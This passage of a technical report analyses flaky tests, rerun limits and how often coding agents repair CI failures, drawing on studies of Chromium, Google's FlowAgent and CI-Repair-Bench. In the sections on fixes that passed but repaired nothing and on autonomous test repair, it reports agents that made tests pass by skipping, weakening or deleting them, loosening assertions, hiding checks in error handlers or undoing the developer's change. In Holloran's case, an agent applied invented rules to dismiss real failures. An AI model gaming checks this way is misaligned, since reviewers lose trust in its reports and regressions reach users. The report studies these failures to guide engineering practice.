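|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier log-based detector | 0.627 | 0.739 | 0.667 |
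| FlakeDetector, best F1 (support vector machine) | 0.734 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| FlakeDetector, best precision (neural network) | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.797 |

Ge and Zhang's model with the best average F1 did worse than the earlier detector in two of the ten projects, although they wrote that their models consistently beat it. On average, about a quarter of the failures that this model classified as flaky had the non-flaky label. That is accurate enough for choosing which jobs to rerun first, since a job with a real failure will normally fail again, but not for ignoring a failure.

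The trust score was the most informative feature in most projects, but it may not transfer well to a project where agents write many of the commits. If the agents all push from one account, the score would reflect a mix of tasks and model versions and might be little help in judging the next commit.

### Can a language model recognise a flaky test by reading it?

Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b whether a test was flaky, giving them only the test's code. The prompts ranged from a bare question to one with reasoning instructions and six worked examples.

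One dataset, IDoFT, had 3,813 tests; 85% were flaky, and the rest were flaky tests that had been repaired. The other, FlakeBench, had 8,574 tests, and only 3% were flaky. Because the proportions differ so much, the fairest score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The best MCC was 0.27 on IDoFT and 0.17 on FlakeBench, both from GPT-OSS-120b. In the FlakeBench result, about nine in ten of the tests that the model called flaky were not flaky. On IDoFT, no model beat the F1 score of calling every test flaky.

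The answers weren't stable either. Up to a quarter of GPT-4o's answers changed from one run to the next, even with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero.

These models are well behind the current ones, but a better model may not help much if the necessary information isn't in the test. Two reviewers read 50 flaky tests and rated how likely a competent Java developer would be to recognise each one as flaky, and their average rating was near the middle of the scale. Some tests had a visible flaw, such as expecting a fixed order from data that has none. In another test, a counter kept its value from an earlier run, but the code that changed it was in a different file. Berndt and colleagues suggest that agents able to look up such files may do better, and a few informal trials with the relevant code added were consistent with this. An agent in a retry loop normally has the repository,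 the log and the diff, so the study understates what it could do.

Older classifiers scored much higher, but *NeuroFlake* (2026) describes their tendency to memorise surface cues, such as a variable called waitTime. At SAP, the models of Berndt, Nochta and Bach reached an F1 of 0.94 on data from a dedicated rerun experiment but 0.75 on everyday CI results. The word most strongly associated with flakiness was "virtual", SAP's term for tables held in remote databases. Developers can't stop testing those tables just because the tests are often flaky.

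### Flaky tests also find real faults

The main objection to ignoring failures of flaky tests is that the same test can fail at random one day and because of a regression the next. Alshammari and colleagues cite a study of Firefox in which crash reports from users rose sharply when developers had ignored such failures.

Chromium gives the most detailed evidence. Its pipeline reruns a failed test up to five times. If the test passes on a rerun, the pipeline counts the failure as flaky and lets the build continue. Otherwise, it treats the failure as a real fault. Haben and colleagues collected 10,000 builds from March to December 2022. They trained a model on the first 8,000 to predict flakiness from the words in a test's code, then tried it on the failures in the last 2,000.

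The model would have labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 fault-revealing failures (76.2%) as flaky, despite having 99.2% precision and 98.9% recall. Flaky failures outnumbered real ones by more than 90 to 1, so misclassifying most of the real ones barely lowered its precision.

The model dismissed 76% of the real failures. Tests with a history of flakiness produced 463 of these, or 20% of all real failures. The other 1,305, or 56%, came from tests with no such history, and the model simply misjudged them. The 76% is therefore not the share of faults a team would miss by ignoring flaky tests, though people, including Alshammari and colleagues, sometimes cite it that way.

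Ignoring every test that has ever flaked would still be dangerous. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault, 38.3% also flaked in another build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real failure, every test that revealed the failure also flaked in another build, so a loop that ignored such tests would have missed these failures. The true figures may be lower, because a very flaky test can fail six times in a row and be counted as revealing a real fault. Haben and colleagues acknowledge this but had no practical way to check.

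### Two learned rules that proved false

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also make up reasons to ignore a failure. In *Flake or Failure?* (Holloran, 2026), a developer describes running a group of agents on eight repositories for five months. The lead agent wrote down what it learned about noise in CI, and two of its rules turned out to be wrong.

The first rule was that preview builds on Netlify, a web-hosting service, always failed in two of the projects and could be ignored. Then a pull request came in where only the preview had failed, with a note explaining the failure away. Holloran opened the log and found a real error: an import that worked in development and in the tests but broke the production build. Only the preview ran a full production build, so no other check could have caught the error.

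The other rule concerned pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. GitHub withholds ordinary credentials from runs that Dependabot starts, so the end-to-end tests failed every time, and the agent learned to attribute these failures to the missing credentials. This was correct until Holloran pushed a commit to one of those branches. That run had the credentials but failed because a fault in the database setup made three parts of the application return server errors. A pull request with no dependency changes had failed the same two tests hours earlier, which would have been a useful clue.

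Holloran now requires the agent to quote the log line that shows a failure is flaky, and to keep the date and evidence with every note. Reading the log would have exposed both errors, but it wouldn't settle every case. One login test fails in about one run in ten on the unmodified main branch and three in ten on some other branches, so Holloran's agents try to reproduce that failure on main instead of rerunning the pull request. This is one developer's experience, with no count of how often the other rules were right, but it shows how a rule can go out of date while the agent keeps applying it.

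### What each mistake costs

How sure an agent should be that a failure is flaky depends on what it will do next. Zhu and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to rerunning a persistent failure, 8 to sending a flaky failure to a person, and 0.15 to the rerun itself. If *p* is the chance that the failure is flaky, the average penalty is 0.15 + (1 − *p*) for a rerun and 8*p* for calling a person. On those numbers, an agent should rerun whenever *p* is above 1.15/9, or about 13%, even if it thinks the failure is probably real.

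The calculation changes if the agent ignores failures it labels "flaky". Suppose a missed regression is 8 times as bad as a needless investigation, and *p* is the probability that the failure is flaky. The expected loss is then 8(1 − *p*) for ignoring the failure and *p* for investigating it, so the agent should ignore it only if *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%. The ratio of 8 is only an illustration, and it would be far too low for a payment system or a medical device.

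A needless edit does more harm than an investigation, because somebody has to review it and it may stay in the code after the original problem has gone. But a reviewer can see the edit in the diff and question it. A missed regression gets merged with a passing build, and a user may be the next person to notice it.

Haben and colleagues also trained their model on individual Chromium failures instead of tests, and that version dismissed only 20.3% of the real ones. Adding each test's running time and flake rate improved the MCC from 0.25 to 0.42 but raised the share of real failures dismissed to 42.3%. In the 2,000 test builds, the extra information would have saved about 16,000 needless investigations and hidden about 510 more real failures. On these figures, it is worth using only if missing a real failure does less harm than about 32 needless investigations. Coding agents make an investigation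 much less work than it was in 2022, but a missed regression does as much harm as before, so a team that uses them has less reason to add the extra information.

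## How many reruns to allow, and what a pass then proves

Each rerun gives another chance to pass not only to a correct change but also to a change with an intermittent defect. A team can calculate both effects with simple probability and use them to set a sensible limit before it turns on a retry loop.

### What reruns gain

If each test in the earlier pipeline of 1,000 tests instead failed falsely in only 0.05% of runs, a correct change would get a red build 39% of the time. We assume for now that the tests fail independently of each other, and that a rerun is independent of the run before it.

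If the agent reruns the whole pipeline up to twice and accepts the first green build, a correct change stays red only if all three runs fail, which happens about 6% of the time (0.39^3). Rerunning only the failed tests works much better, because tests that already passed can't fail on the rerun. A test then has to fail twice in a row to keep the build red, with probability 0.0005^2, so across 1,000 tests a single rerun leaves about 0.025% of correct changes red.

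Many CI services rerun whole jobs, not single tests. If the team splits its 1,000 tests evenly over ten jobs, one rerun of the failed jobs leaves 2.4% of correct changes red. On GitHub Actions, according to Datadog's *Automatic retries*, retries can start only after the whole workflow has finished, and they repeat every failed job, even those Datadog considers not worth retrying. Datadog's separate feature for single tests, described in *Auto Test Retries*, repeats a failing test until it passes or runs out of attempts.

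Chromium's continuous integration relies heavily on reruns. In each of the 10,000 builds that Haben and colleagues collected, at least one test failed and then passed, so every build would have failed on its first results alone. The average build had 178 such tests. With up to five reruns of each failed test, about three quarters of the builds had no failing tests left.

### When failures are not independent

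Real flaky failures are often far from independent. *Systemic Flakiness* examined 810 flaky tests from Java projects whose test suites had each run 10,000 times. Three quarters of the tests belonged to a cluster that tended to fail together, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. If all 1,000 tests in the example were in groups of that size, and the tests in each group always failed together, only 3.6% of correct changes would get a red first build. But each red build would contain many failures and look more like a regression.

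Network problems and unstable external services were the main causes of these clusters, and they can also make a rerun fail for the same reason as the first run. If 1% of builds start during an outage that outlasts all the reruns, at least 1% of correct changes will fail every run, 40 times as many as the formula predicts.

During an outage, waiting between reruns helps more than adding reruns. If a job takes two minutes to fail, the first run and five immediate reruns finish in 12 minutes, before a 15-minute outage ends. With a ten-minute wait before each rerun, the second rerun starts after 24 minutes and passes. CircleCI's *Automatic reruns of steps released* describes a setting that delays reruns by up to ten minutes.

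Rerunning a test by itself can also make it less likely to pass. Alshammari and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the flaky tests kept failing when rerun in isolation. Some tests, for example, need data that an earlier test leaves behind. If an isolated rerun fails, it is worth rerunning the whole job once before treating the failure as real.

### What reruns lose

Suppose the change contains a real defect, such as a race condition, that makes one test fail in a fraction *q* of runs. Without reruns, the pipeline catches the defect with probability *q*. If a single pass is enough and the agent may rerun the test *k* times, the pipeline catches the defect only if the test fails *k* + 1 times in a row, which has probability *q*^(*k* + 1). For a defect that fails 80% of runs, allowing two reruns reduces the chance of catching it from 80% to 51%.

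| The defect fails in | Caught with no rerun | One rerun | Two reruns | Five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% of runs | 95% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 80% of runs | 80% | 64% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| 20% of runs | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.006% |

Reruns never hide a regression that fails every time. An intermittent defect that gets through may still fail in a later build, but that build will probably be for somebody else's pull request, where the failure looks unrelated to the changes there.

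Requiring a failed test to pass two reruns, not just one of them, keeps most of the gain from retrying and catches more defects. If a defect makes a test fail in 80% of runs, this stricter rule catches it 77% of the time, compared with 51% when one passing rerun is enough. In the 1,000-test example, only 0.05% of correct changes stay red. The rule blocks more builds when tests are very flaky. A test that fails harmlessly in 10% of runs would block 1.9% of builds, compared with 0.1% under the looser rule.

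The number of passes after a failure that hide a defect depends on how many "flaky" failures are really defects, and good figures are scarce. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* mentions that the software company Kong set agents to work on its 15 flakiest tests, and two turned out to be failing because of real bugs. As a rough illustration, suppose that 150 failures split in the same proportion, with 130 harmless and 20 caused by defects, and that the harmless ones pass 95% of reruns while those caused by defects pass 20%.

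After one rerun, about 124 harmless failures and four defects have passed, so 3% of the passes hide a defect. If the agent allows two reruns and accepts any pass, the share is 5%, and with five reruns it is 9%. If the defects fail in only 20% of runs, the share is 11% after one rerun, close to the 13% of initial failures that were defects. A pass on a rerun rules out a regression that always fails, but it is weak evidence against a defect that rarely causes a failure.

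### What a pass after an edit proves

A test that fails in 10% of runs will pass 90% of the time after a useless edit. This can lead to what tianpan.co calls a "phantom fix": an unrelated test fails, the agent changes code in response, the test happens to pass, and the agent credits its edit. The project then keeps an unnecessary retry or a longer timeout.

The opposite mistake is a "false revert", in which the agent abandons a correct edit because something unrelated failed on the next run. In the 1,000-test pipeline, 39% of correct edits would get a red build, and an agent that judged its work only by the build result would discard them. It can avoid most of these mistakes by checking whether the failing test is the one it was trying to fix. The post is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how often either mistake occurs.

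If an edit doesn't change a test's failure rate *f*, the test will still pass *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. To keep that probability below 5%, the agent needs 29 straight passes for a test that failed in 10% of runs before the edit, and 299 for one that failed in 1%. The number of passes needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) faced the same arithmetic in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* when they checked whether a coding benchmark's offline mode rejects patches it should accept. It rejected none of the 59 patches it could affect, but the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%. Lowering that limit to 3% would have required 99 patches with no rejections. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks, so the evidence is weaker still if patches for the same task tend to behave alike. Likewise, 29 passes in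 one minute on one machine may be much weaker evidence than 29 independent passes.

Doing 299 runs takes about ten minutes for a two-second test and about 12 days for an hour-long pipeline. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) suggests a few reruns for each commit, more at night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. Even 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing a test that fails once in 10,000 runs.

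It often takes less work to reproduce the failure before editing the code. A test with a harmless 10% failure rate would fail three reruns in a row only one time in 1,000. If the test fails all three on the unedited code, a single pass after the edit is much stronger evidence that the edit fixed the problem.

#### Several attempts make luck more likely

Running the tests again after a useless edit is equivalent to a rerun. If a defect makes a test fail in 80% of runs, an agent that tries three useless edits has a 49% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the pipeline also allows two reruns before those edits, the test runs six times, including the first run. The pipeline catches the defect only if all six runs fail, which happens 26% of the time. A retry budget should therefore count reruns and repair attempts together.

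*FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that makes up to 18 attempts to repair each flaky test at Uber. Suppose such a tool accepted an edit only after 29 straight passes, on a test that fails in 10% of runs. Each useless edit would have a 4.7% chance of being accepted, but if all 18 edits were useless, the chance of accepting at least one would be 58%. The tool would need to require 56 straight passes per edit to keep that overall risk below 5%.

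Repeated attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. tianpan.co's *Your Retry Logic Is Teaching the Agent the Wrong Lesson* points out that an agent's retry isn't a repeat of the same request, because the model may produce something different each time. An agent that gets a step right 25% of the time will succeed 68% of the time with three retries. The post recommends recording the number of attempts to distinguish a success on the fourth try from one on the first.

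### When a rerun is worth its cost

Let *r* be the cost of a rerun, *C* the cost of a repair attempt, and *p* the chance that the failure is flaky. Assume first that a flaky failure always passes on the next run. Repairing immediately costs *C*. Rerunning first costs *r*, plus *C* if the failure is real, so its expected cost is *r* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Rerunning first is cheaper on average when *r* is less than *pC*.

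A comparison of reruns and repair attempts should count waiting and review time as well as computing. Ziftci and colleagues report that a repair attempt by Google's FlowAgent took a median of 9.85 minutes to produce a fix and used about 424,000 tokens on average, and a developer still had to read the result. If a repair attempt takes as much time and computing as ten reruns, the agent should rerun first when the chance of flakiness is above 10%.

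Of the ten projects where Ge and Zhang labelled failed jobs, only four had a flaky share above 10%. In the other six, rerunning every failure first would waste more than it saved, so the agent would need some other sign of flakiness, from the log or the test's history. A team that used Ge and Zhang's 67.73% for *p* would rerun almost everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against using the figure this way.

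This rule and the similar one from Zhu and colleagues both require *p* to be a real probability, meaning that about 30% of the failures a model gives a 30% chance of being flaky should turn out to be flaky. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted SCOUT's scores to fit this definition, the total cost of its decisions on simulated failures fell from 765 to 497 with the same threshold. An agent's statement that it is "90% sure" would also need to be checked against past results.

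#### When to stop

Each failed rerun makes flakiness less likely, so the rule has to be applied again with a lower *p*. *p* falls faster when flaky failures usually pass on a rerun. Of Ge and Zhang's 35,634 flaky builds, 71% changed outcome after a single rerun, and the other 10,406 (29%) needed more.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) calculates the chance that a failing flaky test passes at least once in *n* further runs as 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is its pass rate. With *s* at 71%, three reruns would produce a pass for 98% of flaky failures, and five would for 99.8%. This roughly agrees with Ge and Zhang's finding that 99% of flaky jobs passed within five reruns. But some builds needed as many as 20, which would almost never happen if every rerun had a 71% chance of passing. Some flaky builds pass much less often, or can't pass until an outage ends.

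The next table uses the 71% pass rate and assumes that a repair attempt uses as many resources as ten reruns. Another rerun is worthwhile as long as 0.71 times the current chance that the failure is flaky is above 10%.

| Chance of flakiness at first | After one failed rerun | After two | After three | Reruns worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | None |
| 30% | 11% | 3% | 1% | One |
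| 50% | 22% | 8% | 2% | Two |
| 90% | 72% | 43% | 18% | Four |

A connection timeout before any test has started might belong in the last row, and an unexplained test failure in one of the first two. If a team's flaky failures pass less often on rerun, each failed rerun lowers the chance of flakiness by less, but each further rerun is also less likely to help. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated failures, reruns rarely passed. After three failed reruns, their formula gives an 8% chance that at least one of the next five will pass.

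A job that fails every allowed rerun may still be flaky, as four jobs in Ge and Zhang's sample of 50 were. At that point the agent should investigate further or ask for help, because more reruns are unlikely to show whether the failure is real.

### Limits in real products

Most CI services set low limits. Buildkite's automatic retry makes up to two reruns by default, whatever error code the job returned, so it also repeats jobs that failed because the code didn't compile. CircleCI allows one to five reruns of a failed step, and its *Automatic retry of workflows released* describes the same range for workflows. A workflow rerun repeats only the failed jobs. If a team sets both limits to five and the step count restarts with each workflow rerun, one step could run 36 times.

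GitLab allows at most two automatic retries, according to GitLab's *Increase CI/CD YAML Global 'Retry' Keyword Default Options*, a request to raise the limit to five. Another proposal, GitLab's *Increase maximum job retries to 20*, bases its case on the low price of spot machines, which a cloud provider can take back at any time. At a tenth of the normal price, a team could retry a job ten times before a regular machine became cheaper. That argument is fair for jobs that fail because the provider took back the machine, but for failed tests it leaves out the waiting time and the growing chance of missing a defect.

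GitHub's limit is much higher. *Actions workflows are limited to 50 reruns* (2026) explains that the company introduced it because some automations attempted hundreds of retries and put extra load on the system. That limit is far too high to serve as a team's retry budget.

Limits on repair attempts are less common. According to Codegen's *Check Suite Auto-fixer*, the company's coding agent stops after three attempts per pull request and then flags the failure for a person, although enterprise customers can change the number. Google gives FlowAgent 100 tool calls and 30 minutes. It chose the time limit because the median developer makes another edit about 27 minutes after a test failure is reported, and a fix that arrives later may no longer apply.

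The table's last column gives the chance that a defect which fails 80% of runs still shows as a failure after the product reaches its rerun limit.

| Product | What it repeats | Limit | Defect still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A failed job | Two reruns | 51% |
| Buildkite | A failed job | Two reruns by default | 51% |
| OpenAI's babysit-pr skill | A failure that is probably flaky | Three reruns | 41% |
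| Codegen | A repair attempt | Three attempts by default | 41%, if the edits have no effect |
| CircleCI | A failed step | Up to five reruns | 26% |
| Chromium's pipeline | A failed test | Up to five reruns | 26% |
| GitHub | A workflow or some of its jobs | 50 reruns | 0.001% |

### A worked retry budget

Suppose the team behind the Java library has a pipeline like the one above, with 1,000 slightly flaky tests, and that a repair attempt costs it as much as ten reruns. It could start with these limits:

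| Situation | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The job fails before any test starts, with a network error | Four reruns, ten minutes apart | The agent calls a person |
| A test fails and the log doesn't explain why | Two reruns of that test on the unedited code | If both pass, the agent records the failure and continues; otherwise it investigates |
| The agent decides to edit | Three repair attempts and 30 minutes of work in total | The agent calls a person |
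| A different test fails after a repair | Two reruns of that test | If both pass, the agent keeps the repair |

Four reruns are acceptable in the first row because no test has run yet, so the reruns can't turn a failing test into a passing one. The second row allows more reruns than the cost rule would for many unexplained failures, but rerunning one test costs much less than rerunning a job. The limit of three repair attempts comes from Codegen, not from a calculation, so the team should adjust it once it knows how often its agent succeeds on the second and third try.

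Suppose the search test from earlier, which returned two results instead of three, has a real race condition that makes it fail in 80% of runs. The first run misses the defect 20% of the time, whatever the rerun limit. If the first run fails, both reruns pass only 4% of the time, so the agent will almost certainly investigate.

The agent first runs the test ten times on the unedited code, which takes about 20 seconds, and sees eight failures. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true failure rate could be as low as 50%, so the agent requires six straight passes after each edit. Even at a 50% failure rate, the chance that any of three useless edits would pass six times in a row is less than 5%.

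The second edit passes all six runs, and the agent pushes it. An unrelated test then fails in the full pipeline, as will happen after about four in ten correct edits. The agent reruns that test twice, it passes both times, and the agent keeps the edit. In the pull request, the agent reports eight failures in ten runs before the edit and none in six afterwards, along with the edit that didn't work and the unrelated failure.

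## How often agents repair failing builds

The number of repair attempts a team should allow depends on how often an attempt succeeds. Published success rates range from about 8% to 70%, largely because the studies include different failures and count success differently. The two largest studies also exclude flaky failures as far as possible, so their figures apply to the part of a retry loop after the reruns.

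### FlowAgent at Google

FlowAgent works on tests that fail after a developer proposes a change but before it is merged. It ignores known flaky tests and tests that were already failing, and it skips changes that don't compile, were made by automated tools, have since been edited by the developer, or include more than 100 files or 1,000 lines. It would therefore skip dependency updates from bots like Renovate, the kind of pull request that Elastic's agent repaired 24 times in its first month.

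FlowAgent starts with the test logs, the description of the change and its diff. It can then search and edit files, build the code and run tests until it reaches its limit of 100 tool calls or 30 minutes. Before accepting an edit, the system checks that the agent ran the tests in its last round, and runs them itself if not, in case the model hallucinated a pass. The tests need to pass only once. Few of these passes should be due to luck, because Google has already filtered out the known flaky tests, but it can't filter out those it hasn't yet noticed. Finally, two filters discard the fix if the developer has since edited or merged the change.

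The model is an internal 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code. Before the launch, Ziftci and colleagues ran FlowAgent on 195 randomly chosen test failures from 37 teams. Three experienced developers judged whether each fix suited the failure and the intent of the change, then met to settle their disagreements. They considered 131 of the fixes (67.18%) correct. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 73%. The developers didn't own the code, so they may also have misjudged some fixes.

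The 67% seems to be the share of FlowAgent's fixes that were correct, not the share of all failures it repaired. Ziftci and colleagues say the fix was wrong or not quite right in the other 64 cases, which implies that FlowAgent produced a fix every time. In production, it finds a fix for only 54% of the changes it attempts. If two thirds of those fixes are correct, about 36% of attempts end in a correct fix.

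#### From failing tests to applied fixes

Google turned FlowAgent on for the whole company in October 2025. The table follows the changes from there.

| Stage | Changes | Share of previous stage | Why the rest dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | – | – |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% | The first filters skipped them |
| It found a fix | 421,818 | 54% | Mostly the limits on time and tool calls |
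| It posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% | The developer had already edited or merged the change |
| The developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% | The developer never opened the fix |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% | The developer opened the fix but didn't use it |

Developers applied 9.7% of the posted fixes, which is 3.7% of the changes FlowAgent attempted and 1.1% of all changes with failing tests. These percentages don't measure how often the fixes were correct, because developers never opened nearly four in five posted fixes. If the experts' 67% correctness rate held for all posted fixes, about 198,500 would be correct, seven times as many as developers applied.

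Timing explains some of the gap. A quarter of developers make their next edit within seven minutes of a failure, while half of FlowAgent's fixes take about ten minutes or more. One developer spent a day debugging a failure by hand, then found that FlowAgent had already posted the right answer. Others typed the suggested fix themselves because they wanted a slightly different style or worried it would conflict with their own edits. Developers applied 60% of the fixes they previewed in Google's code editor but only 38% of those they previewed in its code review tool. The same agent produced both sets of fixes, so the difference probably has more to do with how people work than with the quality of the fixes.

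An applied fix isn't necessarily correct. Some developers edit a fix after applying it, and Ziftci and colleagues give no figures for later reverts or bugs. FlowAgent also uses tokens on fixes that developers don't apply. In total, it has used 643 billion tokens, or about 22.5 million for each change where a developer applied a fix.

#### Fixes that passed but repaired nothing

Some of the fixes that developers rejected made the tests pass without solving the problem. One set the test framework to ignore the failing test and left a note to investigate it later. Another put the check on a bill's total price inside an error handler that hid the failure. In a third case, a test expected two messages when it should have expected three, and FlowAgent changed it to accept any number above two. FlowAgent also sometimes undid the developer's own change. The final test run can't catch any of these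 problems because the tests pass.

The prompt may contribute to the problem because it instructs the model to compare the expected and actual values in the log and suggests updating the test's expected values as a possible repair. That is often right, since a developer who deliberately changes what the code does has to update its tests too. But if the change introduced a regression, the updated test would accept the wrong result and could fail when somebody fixes the code. Ziftci and colleagues say the prompt clearly instructs the model not to revert changes or comment out tests, but the published template contains neither instruction. They don't say how often the problem occurs. They are adding a step that checks each fix for removed tests and reverted changes.

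### When the whole pipeline has to pass

FlowAgent repairs only failing tests. In *CI-Repair-Bench*, Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026) collected 567 failures from the GitHub Actions pipelines of 103 popular Python projects, including formatting errors, dependency conflicts and faulty configuration. Their repair program reads the logs, looks for the faulty lines and submits a single patch. GitHub then reruns the project's workflow, without duplicate jobs for other operating systems or Python versions, and the repair counts only if every remaining job passes. Muna and colleagues removed flaky and unstable failures, so rerunning the same code shouldn't have fixed any of the 567.

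The best model, GPT-5-mini, repaired 107 of them (18.9%). DeepSeek-Coder repaired 15.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2% and GPT-4o-mini 7.9%. These results are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because the models are old and the two from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and GPT-5-mini (August 2025), were small even when they were released. The differences between types of failure are still useful. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results for the nine most common types. One build can have several types of failure.

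| Type of failure | Cases | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 43 | 36% |
| Linting | 208 | 37 | 18% |
| Failing test | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Runtime error | 85 | 9 | 11% |
| Syntax error | 68 | 7 | 10% |
| Dependency problem | 148 | 10 | 7% |
| Environment | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Configuration | 34 | 1 | 3% |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 | 0% |

A formatting error is easy to repair because the log gives the rule and the location, and the tool that found the error can often correct it. The program still failed on almost two thirds of these cases, probably because many builds had other problems too, and a single remaining problem fails the whole workflow. A dependency conflict is harder because the log doesn't show which version requirement to relax. Switching models made little difference to the hardest types of failure. The best model on environment failures, DeepSeek-Chat,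 repaired three of 32.

GPT-4o-mini ranked a relevant file first as often as DeepSeek-Coder did (42.5% of cases) but repaired only half as many builds, so finding the right file wasn't enough either. How the program read the log mattered more. By default, the model read the log in several passes, refining its explanation of the failure. When Muna and colleagues replaced this with a keyword search, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 18.9% to 10.6%. The cost of the whole benchmark also fell, from $295 to $62, so each successful repair cost about $1 instead of $2.80. A team that pays only for tokens might choose the keyword search, but if an engineer has to handle every build the agent can't fix, the more thorough reading is easily worth the extra money.

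CI-Repair-Bench is stricter than a retry loop because it gives the program only one attempt. A pipeline often stops at its first error, which hides any problems in later steps. An agent in a loop could fix that error, push, and see the next one in the new log. In the benchmark, the program has to fix all the problems at once, including any that the original log may not show.

### Newer agents and repeated attempts

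*RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark, using agents that can explore the repository and run some of the checks themselves. Of 408 failures, the open-source agent mini-SWE-agent repaired 19.6% with MiniMax-M2.5, from February 2026, and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from April. These rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5-mini's 18.9%, because the benchmark had changed. Its cases now averaged 3.4 labelled types of failure each, up from 1.6, and the number with type-checking errors had risen from two to 243.

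RETRACE gives an agent notes on how developers fixed similar failures. A pull request that ends with a passing build may also contain abandoned attempts and unrelated work, so it isn't obvious which edit fixed which problem. RETRACE works backward from the final patch and forward through the commits to match edits to problems, and keeps a match only if the logs and code support it. With these notes, the success rates rose to 31.9% and 32.8%. Repair plans from a simpler method based on the same history made the agents do worse than they did without notes, with success rates of 18.4% and 17.9%. The notes added little to the cost of a repair attempt, which still averaged less than 15 cents.

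Part of the gain may come from predicting problems that the log doesn't show yet. If a problem appeared in at least half of the relevant earlier repairs in the same workflow, RETRACE adds it to the agent's list. A loop that reran the pipeline after every edit would find such problems without any notes, but Muna and colleagues ran the full workflow only once, at the end, because repeated runs take a lot of time and computing. They also tested OpenAI's Codex, running MiniMax-M2.5, on 200 of the failures. RETRACE raised its success rate from 15.5% to 27.5%, but this shows little about how Codex performs with OpenAI's own models.

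Evidence on repeated attempts comes from outside the benchmark. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tries to repair software packages that fail to build for RISC-V, a processor design. With GPT-5-mini, it repaired 118 of 219 packages (54%), including 62% of those with dependency failures. Without the system, models given only the logs almost never succeeded. In CI-Repair-Bench, GPT-5-mini repaired only 7% of the dependency problems. Iteration probably accounts for some of that difference, but getting a single package to build is also easier than getting a whole workflow to pass. The system's success rate depended heavily on the model, falling to 26% with Qwen3-max and 18% with DeepSeek-v3.

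Agents that retry can also get a build to pass by weakening or deleting tests. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), several agents together tried to repair tests of a company's user interface. Only 10% of the groups of related tests worked on the first attempt, but 70% eventually did, after an average of 3.4 rounds. Two of the seven successful groups worked only because the agents had weakened or deleted tests, and excluding them lowers the success rate to 50%. These percentages are very rough because there seem to have been only ten groups.

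*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested the newest models covered here, Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, on coding-rule violations that the researchers had planted. These weren't CI failures, though the scoring included a build check. Haiku repaired 26% of the violations alone and 69% with outside feedback on them, Sonnet 46% and 90%, and Fable 45% and 93%. Feedback therefore mattered more than the choice between Sonnet and Fable. It helped most when the code didn't reveal the rule. When the code did reveal it, each model repaired at least 14 of 15 cases without feedback, and Haiku did worse with feedback, repairing only 11. A CI log gives similar feedback about a broken formatting rule, but often much less about a broken environment.

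### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

A rejected pull request, like an unapplied fix at Google, is a poor measure of failure. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, 71% of which were merged. They then read 562 of the rejected ones and attributed 99 (17.6%) to CI or test failures. Another 228 never received a meaningful response from a person, and 142 duplicated other work. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

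Two studies of bug fixes attribute a smaller share of unmerged fixes to CI or build failures. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that maintainers had rejected 46% of the fixes by four agents. CI failures accounted for 21 of the 306 rejected fixes in its sample (6.9%), or 13.5% after excluding the 151 fixes with no clear reason for rejection. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes only seven of 326 unmerged fixes (2.1%) to build failures.

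The studies differ partly because a pull request can have several problems, and the researchers looked for the main reason it wasn't merged. If a maintainer ignores a pull request with a failed check for months and then closes it, one researcher might label it a CI failure and another might label it inactive. Some of the CI failures may not have been the agent's fault. Abujadallah and colleagues mention infrastructure problems among the CI failures in their study, and neither they nor Ehsani and colleagues describe rerunning failed checks to see whether they were flaky.

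In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found clear evidence that the agent had failed in 126 of 353 rejected pull requests (35.7%). This evidence included failing checks and reviewers' comments that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. In 15.4% of merged pull requests, a reviewer had asked for changes or added commits, often to supply missing tests or correct the CI configuration.

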